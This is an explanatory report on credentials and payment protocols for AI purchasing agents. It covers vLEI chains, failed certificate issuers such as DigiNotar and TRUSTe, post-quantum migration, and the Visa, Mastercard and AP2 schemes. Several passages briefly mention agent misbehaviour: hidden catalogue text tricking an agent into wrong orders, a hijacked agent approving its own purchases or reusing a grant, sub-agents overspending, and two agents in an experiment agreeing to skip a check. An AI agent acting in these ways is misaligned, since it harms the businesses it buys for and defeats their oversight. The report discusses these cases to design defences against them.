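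An LEI is public, so anyone can copy the pump maker's code into an agent's documents. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that lets the company prove the code is its own. It uses a system called KERI, in which each participant has a signed history of its keys, called a key event log. Servers called witnesses keep copies of the log so a verifier can check which key is current.

Suppose the pump maker used this system for Monday's grant. The supplier would check the following chain:

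| Link | What the signer states | What the supplier checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEIF to a qualified issuer | This organisation may issue vLEIs | The signature leads to GLEIF's key, and GLEIF's registry still lists the issuer | In use |
| Qualified issuer to the pump maker | This key belongs to the company with this LEI | The signature is valid, and GLEIF's public records show the right company and a current registration | In use |
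| Pump maker to the purchasing manager | This person has this role in the company | The credential leads back to the pump maker's vLEI, and the role covers buying | In use for people |
| Purchasing manager to agent-31 | This agent may spend up to €5,000 before Friday | The manager signed it, it names agent-31's identifier, and the order is within its limits | Proposed |
| Agent-31 to the supplier | This is my answer to your challenge | The agent's key signed the supplier's random number | Proposed as part of this chain |

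The supplier also checks that no credential in the chain has been revoked. The whole chain depends on GLEIF's key, which is its root of trust.

A mistake at any link can make the result wrong. If each of the first four statements had an independent 1% chance of being false, at least one would be false in about 4% of chains (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039). A compromised qualified issuer could create a vLEI for a company that never asked for one. Hood therefore requires verifiers to confirm that the issuer is still accredited, but this helps only after GLEIF has noticed the problem and updated its registry.

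Only the pump maker vouches for the manager's role. For official posts such as chief financial officer, the company can use an Official Organizational Role credential, based on an international list of job titles. A purchasing manager would more likely need an Engagement Context Role credential, in which the company defines the role. If the manager changes jobs, the supplier depends on the company to revoke the credential. Some companies require two people to approve a payment, and GLEIF notes that the credentials will have to support more than one signature.

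The chain identifies a company but doesn't show what the company is licensed to do. Kech points out that a hardware key can't prove that an agent represents "a licensed importer in Rotterdam". A vLEI can supply the importer's identity, but proving the licence would still require a credential from whoever grants it. Unregulated companies can have LEIs too, so Hood goes too far in stating that a vLEI proves an institution is regulated.

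A supplier in Brazil can look up a Dutch company's LEI, but the identifier may not have the same legal effect in both countries. Hood warns that countries differ in which legal entities they recognise. The supplier may also need to know whether the manager's signature binds the company under local law.

### The Agent Mandate Credential

GLEIF's main proposal is a credential that links the manager to the agent, which it calls an Agent Mandate Credential (AMC). The manager would create agent-31's identifier under their own key event log, which would tie the agent to a particular person from the start. GLEIF prefers this to giving the agent a role in the company as if it were an employee.

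The design is unsettled, and GLEIF describes it inconsistently. In an annex to the working paper, the AMC contains the agent's permitted actions, spending limits, trading partners and dates. Elsewhere in the paper, the AMC only identifies the agent, and a separate linked credential contains the limits. GLEIF hasn't defined the exact fields or a standard way for payment providers to check the chain. It also hasn't decided whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent, so the current design doesn't cover the three sub-agents that overspent the pump maker's budget.

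GLEIF also outlines a planned pilot in which a treasury officer would authorise an agent to pay suppliers. The nearest thing to a demonstration is Agent-Anchor, a hackathon entry that let customers check during a call whether a voice agent really represented a company. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes it as a prototype, not a deployed product.

Hood proposes a different final link, the Authorization credential. An officer would sign it for one agent, and the verifier would confirm that the agent's registered owner has the same LEI as the officer's company. Without this check, a genuine officer of one company could authorise an agent that belongs to another. The AMC and the Authorization credential serve much the same purpose, so GLEIF and Hood would need to agree on one format before suppliers could check both with the same software. Otsuka and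 colleagues found a similar problem among commercial agent identity products, which use incompatible credential formats and roots of trust.

### Agents that last for minutes

A third party can examine the pump maker once and then renew its credential from time to time, but agents change much faster. If agent-31 created 50 sub-agents on each of 250 working days, the pump maker would need 12,500 mandates a year. An outside issuer that checked each application by hand would probably not finish before the sub-agents had completed their work. GLEIF warns that this could strain any system that needs a new third-party check at every step.

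It requires outside checks only at the top of the chain. A qualified issuer verifies the company, the company appoints the manager, and the manager issues and revokes mandates without asking anyone else. This is reasonable for permission to spend the pump maker's money, because the pump maker decides what its agents may spend. It is less convincing for a claim that the agent runs on a secure server or has passed a safety test, because the company has an interest in making that claim whether or not it is true.

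GLEIF also recommends leaving fast-changing information out of the mandate. The €5,000 limit can stay the same all week, but the remaining budget changes with each order and a government can add a customer to a sanctions list overnight. A separate program, which GLEIF calls a policy engine, would check these facts just before the payment. It could belong to the company, its bank, the payment network, a specialist firm or an identity provider such as GLEIF.

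### Who pays for the checks?

According to GLEIF, whoever runs the policy engine would also pay for checking the chain. The cost depends mainly on how often the software has to fetch current keys and revocations from the witnesses. It can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of this data, but takes several seconds if it has none.

GLEIF applies these figures to ordinary consumer purchases in the United States, such as groceries and rides, which it puts at 28 million a day. Let *N* be the number of checks, *h* the share for which the software has recent copies, *w* the time for those checks and *k* the time for the rest, in seconds. The total in server-days is then

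*N* × (*h* × *w* + (1 − *h*) × *k*) ÷ 86,400.

With *w* = 0.001 and *k* = 5, the results are:

| Checks with recent copies | Server-days needed each day |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 |
| 99% | 17 |
| 95% | 81 |
| None | 1,620 |

GLEIF expects a real system to need tens to low hundreds of server-days. If a server costs $0.20 an hour, 81 server-days cost about $390, spread over 28 million purchases. The highest figure is probably too pessimistic, because a server can work on other checks while it waits for a witness.

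The cost of checking matters more for tiny payments between agents. GLEIF imagines a million agents that each make 10,000 payments a day, or ten billion in total, and says that checking a payment could cost as much as the payment itself. On the same assumptions, a five-second check costs about $0.0003 in server time, so server time would cost as much as the payment only for payments worth a small fraction of a cent. Current payments are much larger. On one blockchain, agents and other programs made about 3.1 million payments through the x402 protocol in the 30 days to 29 May 2026, averaging about $0.39 each. Staff, software and fees could still add more to the cost of a check than the servers do.

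A bank could absorb the cost most easily, because it already checks customers and sanctions lists and its payments are usually large. A network that handles very small payments would have to spread the cost over very many of them. GLEIF notes that the operator best able to keep recent copies would also have the lowest costs. That would favour large operators, even if the credentials were open to everyone.

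Keeping copies also makes the checks less current. Hood forbids verifiers from relying on a previous revocation check for a vLEI, but GLEIF considers stored copies essential at consumer scale, so a system can't fully satisfy both. The supplier filling the €3,800 order of shaft seals can easily wait a few seconds for the latest information, while a ten-minute-old copy is probably good enough for a $5 sandwich.

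GLEIF does not specify who should decide how old a copy may be, or who should bear the loss if a revoked mandate is accepted in the meantime. These questions need to be answered together, because a payment network that saves money by keeping copies for a day has little reason to check more often if its customers pay for any resulting fraud.

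## What happens when an issuer fails?

When an issuer fails, verifiers may have to doubt every credential it has signed. This can do far more damage than a bank accepting one revoked mandate, which risks the value of one payment. Agent credentials are too new to have much of a track record, but websites have used signed certificates and trust seals since the 1990s, and some issuers of those certificates and seals failed in ways that issuers of agent credentials could repeat.

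### A break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. It certified websites, including those of the Dutch government, and issued certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. On 17 June 2011, an intruder broke into its web servers. The security company Fox-IT investigated, and its report, *Black Tulip* (2012), reconstructs what followed.

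The intruder reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. Each had a genuine DigiNotar signature, but nobody entitled to the certificate had asked for it. The most harmful covered every Google site with an address ending in google.com, so whoever held its private key could pose as Gmail.

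On 19 July, DigiNotar staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the office's records, and found that some certificates had no matching record. Over the next eight days, the company revoked those it could find. By the end of July it believed it had contained the break-in, but it had missed the Google certificate. It also hadn't told its customers or the authorities promptly. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this first among the problems in the case.

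The public learned of the attack from a Gmail user in Iran, who posted a browser warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites and rejected the certificate despite its valid signature. By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic. Fox-IT found 298,140 internet addresses that had connected through it, 95% of them in Iran.

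Fox-IT could count these addresses because the victims' browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server that the certificate was still valid. The server rejected only certificates that DigiNotar had revoked, and the company couldn't revoke a certificate it didn't know about. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates the company had a record of issuing. The status lists for verifiable credentials have the same weakness. A thief with access to the business register's signing system could create a false company credential and point its `credentialStatus` to any entry that is still 0, meaning not revoked.

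Storing the signing keys in hardware didn't stop the intruder either. DigiNotar kept them in a hardware module in a secured room, and staff activated them with smartcards. But some servers had been signing revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active, and an intruder who controlled those servers could make the module sign other things. A hijacked agent can misuse its wallet in the same way.

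The servers also stored their own logs, which the intruder had tampered with, so Fox-IT couldn't compile a complete list of false certificates. Some might even have had the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. Since nobody could reliably tell them apart, browser makers rejected them all. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that the Dutch government first obtained an exemption for its own certificates, which it believed were safe, and then withdrew that assessment after an audit. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

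### Poor practice at Entrust

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost its place in browsers without such a break-in. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes persistent problems going back to 2020. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Google cited "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress over six years, in a statement quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*.

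Google could remove Entrust gradually because nobody suspected that the existing certificates were false. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), blocking began on 12 November and applied only to new certificates. Websites could use their old ones until they expired, and could gain time by getting another from Entrust just before the cut-off. DigiCert, a competing authority, reports that Apple and Mozilla chose cut-offs later that month.

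### TRUSTe's seals

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites and let those sites display a seal. In January 2006, its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was notorious for installing itself without users' consent. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites to find out whether such members were exceptions.

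The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested each site automatically. The software entered a different email address in every form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a competing seal that examined applicants more closely.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
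|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. Edelman also looked only at sites with forms or downloads, because complex sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Among these, sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy. The good result for BBBOnLine is less certain. If its members had been no better than other sites, there would still have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failures. Among the complex sites, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, but too imprecise to be evidence against the seal.

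SiteAdvisor didn't test exactly what TRUSTe promised. A site could flood its users with email and still meet TRUSTe's rules, as long as its privacy policy disclosed the practice. Edelman, who discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first.

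Later findings weakened that defence. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe, which promised to recheck every member each year, had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013 (FTC, 2014). TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

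### Adverse selection

A seal can be worse than no seal because of adverse selection, in which those who least deserve a certificate want it most. A dishonest website gains a lot from looking trustworthy, while a well-known honest one may not bother to apply.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI agents are malicious. All 50 get a credential from an issuer that checks nothing, as do 475 of the 950 honest agents. Of the 525 holders, 9.5% are malicious, while the 475 agents without the credential are all honest. A supplier that preferred agents with this credential would almost double its risk of dealing with a malicious agent, from the overall rate of 5%.

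Now suppose the issuer rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and none of the honest ones. Only five malicious agents get through, so 5 of 480 holders, or about 1%, are malicious. In general, if the issuer rejects a share *r* of malicious applicants, the malicious share of holders is

50(1 − *r*) ÷ (50(1 − *r*) + 475).

This equals 5% when *r* is one half, so an issuer that catches fewer than half of the malicious applicants makes its credential a bad sign. Edelman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. With *C* for having a credential, it is

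P(*C* | honest) > P(*C* | malicious).

Here the left side is 0.5, because half of the honest agents have the credential, and the right side is 1 − *r*.

| Issuer | Malicious holders | Honest holders | Malicious share of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 50 | 475 | 9.5% |
| Rejects half of malicious applicants | 25 | 475 | 5.0% |
| Rejects 90% | 5 | 475 | 1.0% |
| Rejects 90% each time, but allows ten attempts | About 33 | 475 | 6.4% |

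The last row matters especially for agents, because a rejected agent can reapply under a new identifier. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a malicious agent has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A strict issuer therefore also has to link each application to a person or company that can't easily be replaced.

Verifiers should eventually learn to ignore a worthless credential, but this can take years. Edelman suggests that an issuer's early, respectable members give it a reputation that later members benefit from. Consistent with this, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had no old safety ratings, so the comparison assumes that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

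Payment gives issuers a reason to be lenient. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing when it rejects an applicant.

### Remedies for agent credentials

Browser makers and regulators have tried several remedies, and developers of agent credentials have adopted or proposed versions of most of them:

| Remedy | How it helps | What exists for agent credentials |
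|---|---|---|
| Public log | Outsiders can spot certificates that nobody should have issued | The W3C standard doesn't require one, but a related draft lets issuers publish fingerprints of their credentials |
| Audits | Someone independent examines the issuer | EU law requires them for qualified providers, and `did:trail` plans them |
| Liability | The issuer has a financial reason to be careful | EU law makes all trust service providers liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently, but only qualified ones have to prove that they weren't at fault |
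| Limits on claims | An issuer can't certify things outside its field | EU trusted lists and trust registries can record these limits |
| Several issuers | One false credential isn't enough | A presentation can contain credentials from several issuers, if the verifier asks for them |
| Removal | Verifiers stop accepting a bad issuer | Registries and federations can do this centrally, but a company with its own list has to do it itself |

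### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar attack. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry soon, typically within a day.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the certificate, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without them.
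4. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their own names.

To make the log hard to alter, its operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. A change to any old entry would change this final hash. In a log of about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

With this system in place, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either log the false Google certificate, where Google could find it, or leave it out and have browsers reject it. But a false certificate that is logged still works until somebody notices it. Google can watch the logs all day, while a small pump maker might never look. A log also can't expose a business register that accepted forged papers, because the resulting log entry would look like any other.

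Chrome also based its cut-off for Entrust on these timestamps, so Entrust couldn't have avoided it by backdating new certificates. An agent's credential would need a similar outside timestamp, because its issuer chooses the `validFrom` date.

A log of agent credentials would also have to keep the pump maker's spending limits private. An issuer could log only a hash of each credential, which would let suppliers reject any credential missing from the log. But the pump maker couldn't recognise a false credential in its own name from the hash alone. For company credentials, a reasonable compromise would be to log the company's name openly and hash the rest, since business registers are already public.

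### Audits, liability and limits

DigiNotar was broken into even though auditors had examined it under WebTrust criteria and a Dutch regulator had registered it as a provider of qualified signatures. Audits are probably better at finding long-standing bad habits, such as skipped annual checks, than at catching an intruder. The DigiNotar intruder was active for about five weeks, and the EU's eIDAS regulation requires an audit only every two years. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* criticised the proposal that became eIDAS for mainly extending the existing rules on qualified certificates, under which DigiNotar had failed, to website certificates.

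Liability could make an issuer more careful between audits. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, so it risked little by certifying a bad site. Edelman proposes that certifiers pay for harmful mistakes when they haven't taken reasonable care. The FTC's settlement was a weak substitute because it came to less than $200 for each missed check, while TRUSTe charged its largest customers up to $7,999 a year.

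A legal right to compensation is worth little if the issuer can't pay, and DigiNotar collapsed within weeks. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would give insurers their own reason to inspect issuers' security, but it would raise the price of credentials and might discourage small issuers.

Limits on what an issuer may certify reduce the damage from a break-in. In 2011, browsers generally accepted DigiNotar's signature for any website. If they had accepted it only for Dutch sites, the false Google certificate would have been useless, but false certificates for Dutch government sites would still have worked. Similarly, a supplier can accept the business register's credentials only for company names. An intruder at the register could then invent a company but couldn't certify that its agent had passed a security test.

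### More than one issuer

Having more issuers can increase or reduce the risk, depending on how the supplier uses them. Suppose it accepts a company credential from any one of 200 issuers, so an attacker needs to compromise only one. If each issuer has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

If the supplier instead requires two issuers to confirm the same fact, it accepts a false claim only when both are wrong. If each had a 1% error rate and their errors were independent, that would happen once in 10,000 cases. But the errors might not be independent. For example, a second issuer that copies a company's details from the business register will repeat the register's mistakes. Attacks can be related too. The DigiNotar intruder left a signature that investigators had found after a break-in at another certificate authority,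 Comodo, a few months earlier.

Two credentials also cost more than one, and a new company may have only its registration. The supplier could reasonably limit its request for a credential from a second issuer to large orders.

### Removing a large issuer

When an issuer fails, its honest customers lose their credentials too. After the DigiNotar attack, the Dutch interior minister told citizens not to log in to government websites until the sites had new certificates, Computerwoche reported. DigiNotar had also issued about 4,200 certificates for qualified signatures. Their holders had to find another provider, as Frantzen (2011) noted in *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*.

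The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, but the company's qualified and government certificates weren't all revoked until 28 September. The tax administration kept some of its DigiNotar certificates even longer, after adding other security measures. Pressure to make exceptions for an issuer grows as more people depend on it.

Suppose the business register has issued credentials to 10,000 companies, and an intruder has created another 50. If the supplier can't tell which are false, rejecting every credential from the register stops the 50 frauds but also turns away 10,000 honest customers. The pump maker would be one of them, and it couldn't switch to another issuer, as a website can, because its country has only one official register. It would be better off if it already had a vLEI, the company credential from GLEIF's system, and the supplier accepted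 vLEIs. Otherwise, the supplier could fall back on payment in advance and a phone call.

An issuer that has been removed from a trusted list may also still be accepted if another trusted issuer has vouched for it. Mozilla (2011) found that deleting DigiNotar's root key wasn't enough for this reason, so it added an explicit block. Federations and trust registries that recognise one another create the same risk, so a supplier needs a list of rejected issuers as well as a list of accepted ones.

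### When the signature algorithm fails

All these remedies work only if nobody but the issuer can produce its signature. If someone found a practical way to forge signatures made with a common algorithm, every issuer that uses it could be impersonated at once, however careful it had been. An attacker could sign as the pump maker or the business register without breaking into either. Revocation wouldn't help much, because the attacker could forge the signed status lists as well.

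In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a bug in one program won't remove them.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so an issuer can't tell from the statement whether its own signatures are affected. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

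Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up the same move to quantum-resistant encryption, in a press release (NSA, 2026). An executive order earlier in 2026 had already brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

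In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems related to ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The joint statement describes that work as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the algorithm is far from a practical attack. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also explains that the results don't break lattice cryptography.

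CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing software so that developers can quickly replace any one of them. HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, supports this advice, because an attack described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) significantly weakened it before anyone had put it into production.

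### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Changing the algorithm in a credential is simple in principle. The `proof` field already names the method that produced the signature, and the W3C is drafting post-quantum methods for it. The harder part is coordinating issuers, agents and suppliers that don't all update their software on the same day. A move could go as follows:

1. The pump maker lists everything that it signs or relies on, including credentials, status lists, DID documents and the agent's presentations.
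2. Suppliers install software that can check the new signatures.
3. The pump maker generates a post-quantum key pair and adds the public key to its DID document.
4. It signs each new credential twice, with the old key and the new one. Older software checks the old signature, and updated software requires both.
5. After an agreed date, suppliers reject credentials that have only the old signature.

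The third step has to happen while the old algorithm is still secure. If the pump maker uses its old key to authorise the change, an attacker who could forge that key's signatures could add a key of their own. The fifth step is just as important because, as long as a supplier accepts either signature, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker one.

Every signature in the chain has to be post-quantum, because an attacker who can forge the business register's signature can get around a post-quantum signature on the spending credential. The spending credential expires on Thursday, so the pump maker can use the new method the following week. A company credential that lasts for years would need to be replaced before it expires. Hardware may take longest to change. The NSA warns that the algorithms built into a device's root of trust can be hard to update during the device's lifetime, which could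 affect the chips that attest what software an agent is running.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The signature in the example credential is 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA is 2,420. The five signatures in a chain from GLEIF to agent-31 would grow from 320 bytes to about 12 KB in total. The increase is trivial for a €3,800 order but could be noticeable for agents that make thousands of tiny payments.

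Old credentials also need protection, because they may be evidence in a dispute. Once a signature algorithm is broken, the pump maker could deny having authorised an order and claim that someone forged the credential afterwards. With the method in the W3C draft on fingerprints, the pump maker publishes a hash of each credential when issuing it, and an independent service records the date. A court can later check that the credential existed before forgery became possible. This works only if the hash function is still secure and the pump maker started publishing hashes before the signature algorithm was broken.

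## Who issues and accepts agent credentials today?

Few businesses rely on agent credentials yet, so issuers could still replace the signatures on them fairly easily. Payment companies have gone furthest. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed purchases by AI agents in production since December 2025. Card networks had a head start because they already decide which banks may take part and have rules about who bears the loss in a dispute. The customer's bank can also decline a suspicious payment, whatever credential the agent presents.

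### Visa's register of agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps online shops tell shopping agents apart from programs that copy prices or test stolen card numbers. Visa announced it in October 2025 with Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* lists twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe.

Visa approves an agent and adds it to a register. Whenever the agent visits a shop, its software signs parts of its web request. As Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains, the shop uses the request it received to rebuild the text the agent should have signed, then checks the signature with the agent's public key. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, also looks the agent up in the register, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping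 boom*.

According to Visa's launch announcement, the signed request indicates that the agent wants details of a product or intends to buy it. The request can also help the shop recognise the customer and can contain payment data. But the agent itself states its intent, and Visa's guide doesn't mention any signature by the customer. If hidden text in a catalogue tricks agent-31 into ordering the wrong goods, the order will still have a valid signature from a Visa-approved agent.

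A shop that uses the register accepts Visa's judgement about which agents to approve, much as a browser's users accept its maker's list of certificate authorities. Visa can presumably stop an agent by removing it from the register. The first specifications covered only Visa's own network, as Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reported at launch.

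The signatures follow Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare promotes for signing requests from bots and agents. American Express plans to use it too, according to Digital Transactions.

### Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

Agent Pay is Mastercard's programme for purchases by agents. The documentation of a separate project, Legal Context Protocol, describes its main parts. An agent registers with Mastercard, receives credentials and pays with "agentic tokens", which stand in for the customer's card details. A changing security code fits into the ordinary fields of a card payment, so shops don't have to rewrite their checkout pages. Agent Pay also uses Web Bot Auth to identify the agent.

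None of this shows what the customer allowed the agent to buy. For that, Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a chain of up to three signed credentials. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the draft specification, gives them these contents and lifetimes when the agent shops alone:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
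| 2 | The user's device | The limits on the purchase, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final order and the final payment | About five minutes |

Each of the first two layers names the key that must sign the next one. If agent-32 tried to use agent-31's grant, its signature on the third layer wouldn't match the key in the second. The third layer has two parts, the order for the merchant and the payment details for the card network. Both parts contain the same hash of the order, which stops anyone from attaching the payment to a different order. If the user approves the exact purchase, the second layer contains the final values and lasts about 15 minutes, and no third layer is needed.

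Under the specification, software checks the amount and merchant against the set limits when the agent buys, but the product's brand, colour and size are only for information. If the purchasing manager asked for seals that can stand hot oil, the checks would catch an order for €8,000 but probably not one for the wrong rubber.

Mastercard created the public repository for Verifiable Intent in March 2026, and the specification was still a draft, version 0.1, in April, so GLEIF can't be right to list it among systems running since December 2025. Mastercard's announcement, also titled *Verifiable Intent*, said that tools for using it with Agent Pay were still to come. A blog post by the software vendor ATXP, again titled *Verifiable Intent*, reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026, and credits Verifiable Intent. That payment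 is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't show that the specification is in routine use.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods, and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen where the user reads and approves the purchase. One company can fill several roles.

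Because AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, the trusted surface must not use a language model, and every role must carry out its checks in ordinary code. These rules would have prevented the failure in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' experiment, in which two agents agreed to skip a check.

AP2 calls its signed authorisations mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. A closed mandate of either kind authorises one particular order, while an open one sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet.

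To see how this works, suppose the supplier accepts cards and the purchasing manager has a company card. The supplier now gets paid at once, so it no longer has to worry much about the pump maker's credit. If the manager is present, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. Agent-31 chooses the shaft seals. The supplier creates an order for €3,800 and signs it.
2. Agent-31 asks the credential provider which cards it can use and selects the company card.
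3. Agent-31 drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, and sends them to the trusted surface, which might be a screen in the manager's banking app.
4. The manager reads the order and approves it with a fingerprint. The app signs both mandates with the manager's key. A hash of the supplier's signed order links the two.
5. Agent-31 sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
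6. Agent-31 sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the mandate with the order it signed, then asks its processor to collect the money.
7. The processor confirms that the payment mandate belongs to the same order. The supplier and the processor both return signed receipts.

If agent-31 changed the quantity from 40 seals to 400 after the manager's approval, the hash of the order would change and the supplier would reject the mandate. The card network sees the hash but may not see the order, so the supplier's signature must contain a random element. Otherwise, someone could hash likely orders and look for a match.

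If the manager will be away when agent-31 buys the seals, the manager signs limits instead of an order:

1. On Monday, agent-31 drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable seals and suppliers, and the payment mandate sets a budget of €5,000 and names the company card.
2. The manager approves both on the trusted surface, which signs them. Each contains agent-31's public key, so no other agent can use it. The manager then leaves.
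3. On Tuesday, agent-31 finds the seals, and the supplier creates and signs the order for €3,800.
4. Agent-31 prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order. It signs them with its own key and links them to the open ones by hashes.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks that the payment is within the manager's limits and returns a token.
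6. The supplier receives the token with the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks that the order matches the one it signed and is within the limits.
7. The processor makes its own checks and collects the money, and agent-31 gets its receipts.

If the supplier's software doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must treat the order as breaking that limit. It can then return an error that brings the manager back to approve the order in person. A merchant can also require the manager's approval in person if the request is too vague, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

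Limits on items and suppliers would not have stopped the catalogue theft, because the thief changed the delivery address. The manager might have spotted the strange address, but only if they had been present and the trusted surface had displayed it.

AP2 also bars an agent from using one grant twice. After agent-31 has presented an open mandate, it may not present another unless it receives a signed rejection of the first. A hijacked agent might ignore this rule. The credential provider can better enforce it, because agent-31 needs a new token from the provider for each payment, and the provider could refuse the second request. The specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

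### Who vouches for the user's consent?

The supplier has never met the manager and can't see the trusted surface, so it has to rely on someone's assurance that the manager approved the mandates. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to provide that assurance.

In the first, an outside issuer gives the user a credential in advance, and the trusted surface uses the key in that credential to sign mandates. The supplier trusts the issuer to make sure that the surface signs only after the user agrees. The same credential works with any number of agents. AP2's example is a payment card credential of a type defined by EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards.

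In the second, the company that provides the agent signs the mandates with its own key. This is simpler because the user doesn't need a credential, but the supplier has to decide whether to trust every company that offers a shopping agent. The manager signs nothing, so the supplier has to rely on the provider's claim that the manager clicked "approve". The provider must keep its key out of the agent's reach, or a hijacked agent could approve its own purchases.

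### The three schemes compared

| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent | Visa | Mastercard registers the agent, and the user's device names its key | The user names the agent's key, or the agent's provider does so for the user |
| What the user signs | Nothing in the agent's request | The exact purchase or a set of limits | The exact purchase or a set of limits, unless the provider signs for the user |
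| What the merchant checks | The agent's signature and its entry in Visa's register | The chain of signatures, and whether the order is within the limits | The mandate against the merchant's own order, and any limits |
| Who can stop an agent | Visa, by removing it from the register | Mastercard, by refusing it tokens | The credential provider, by refusing it tokens, or any verifier that stops trusting its provider |
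| Format | Signed web requests and the network's register | SD-JWT credentials and the network's register | SD-JWT credentials |
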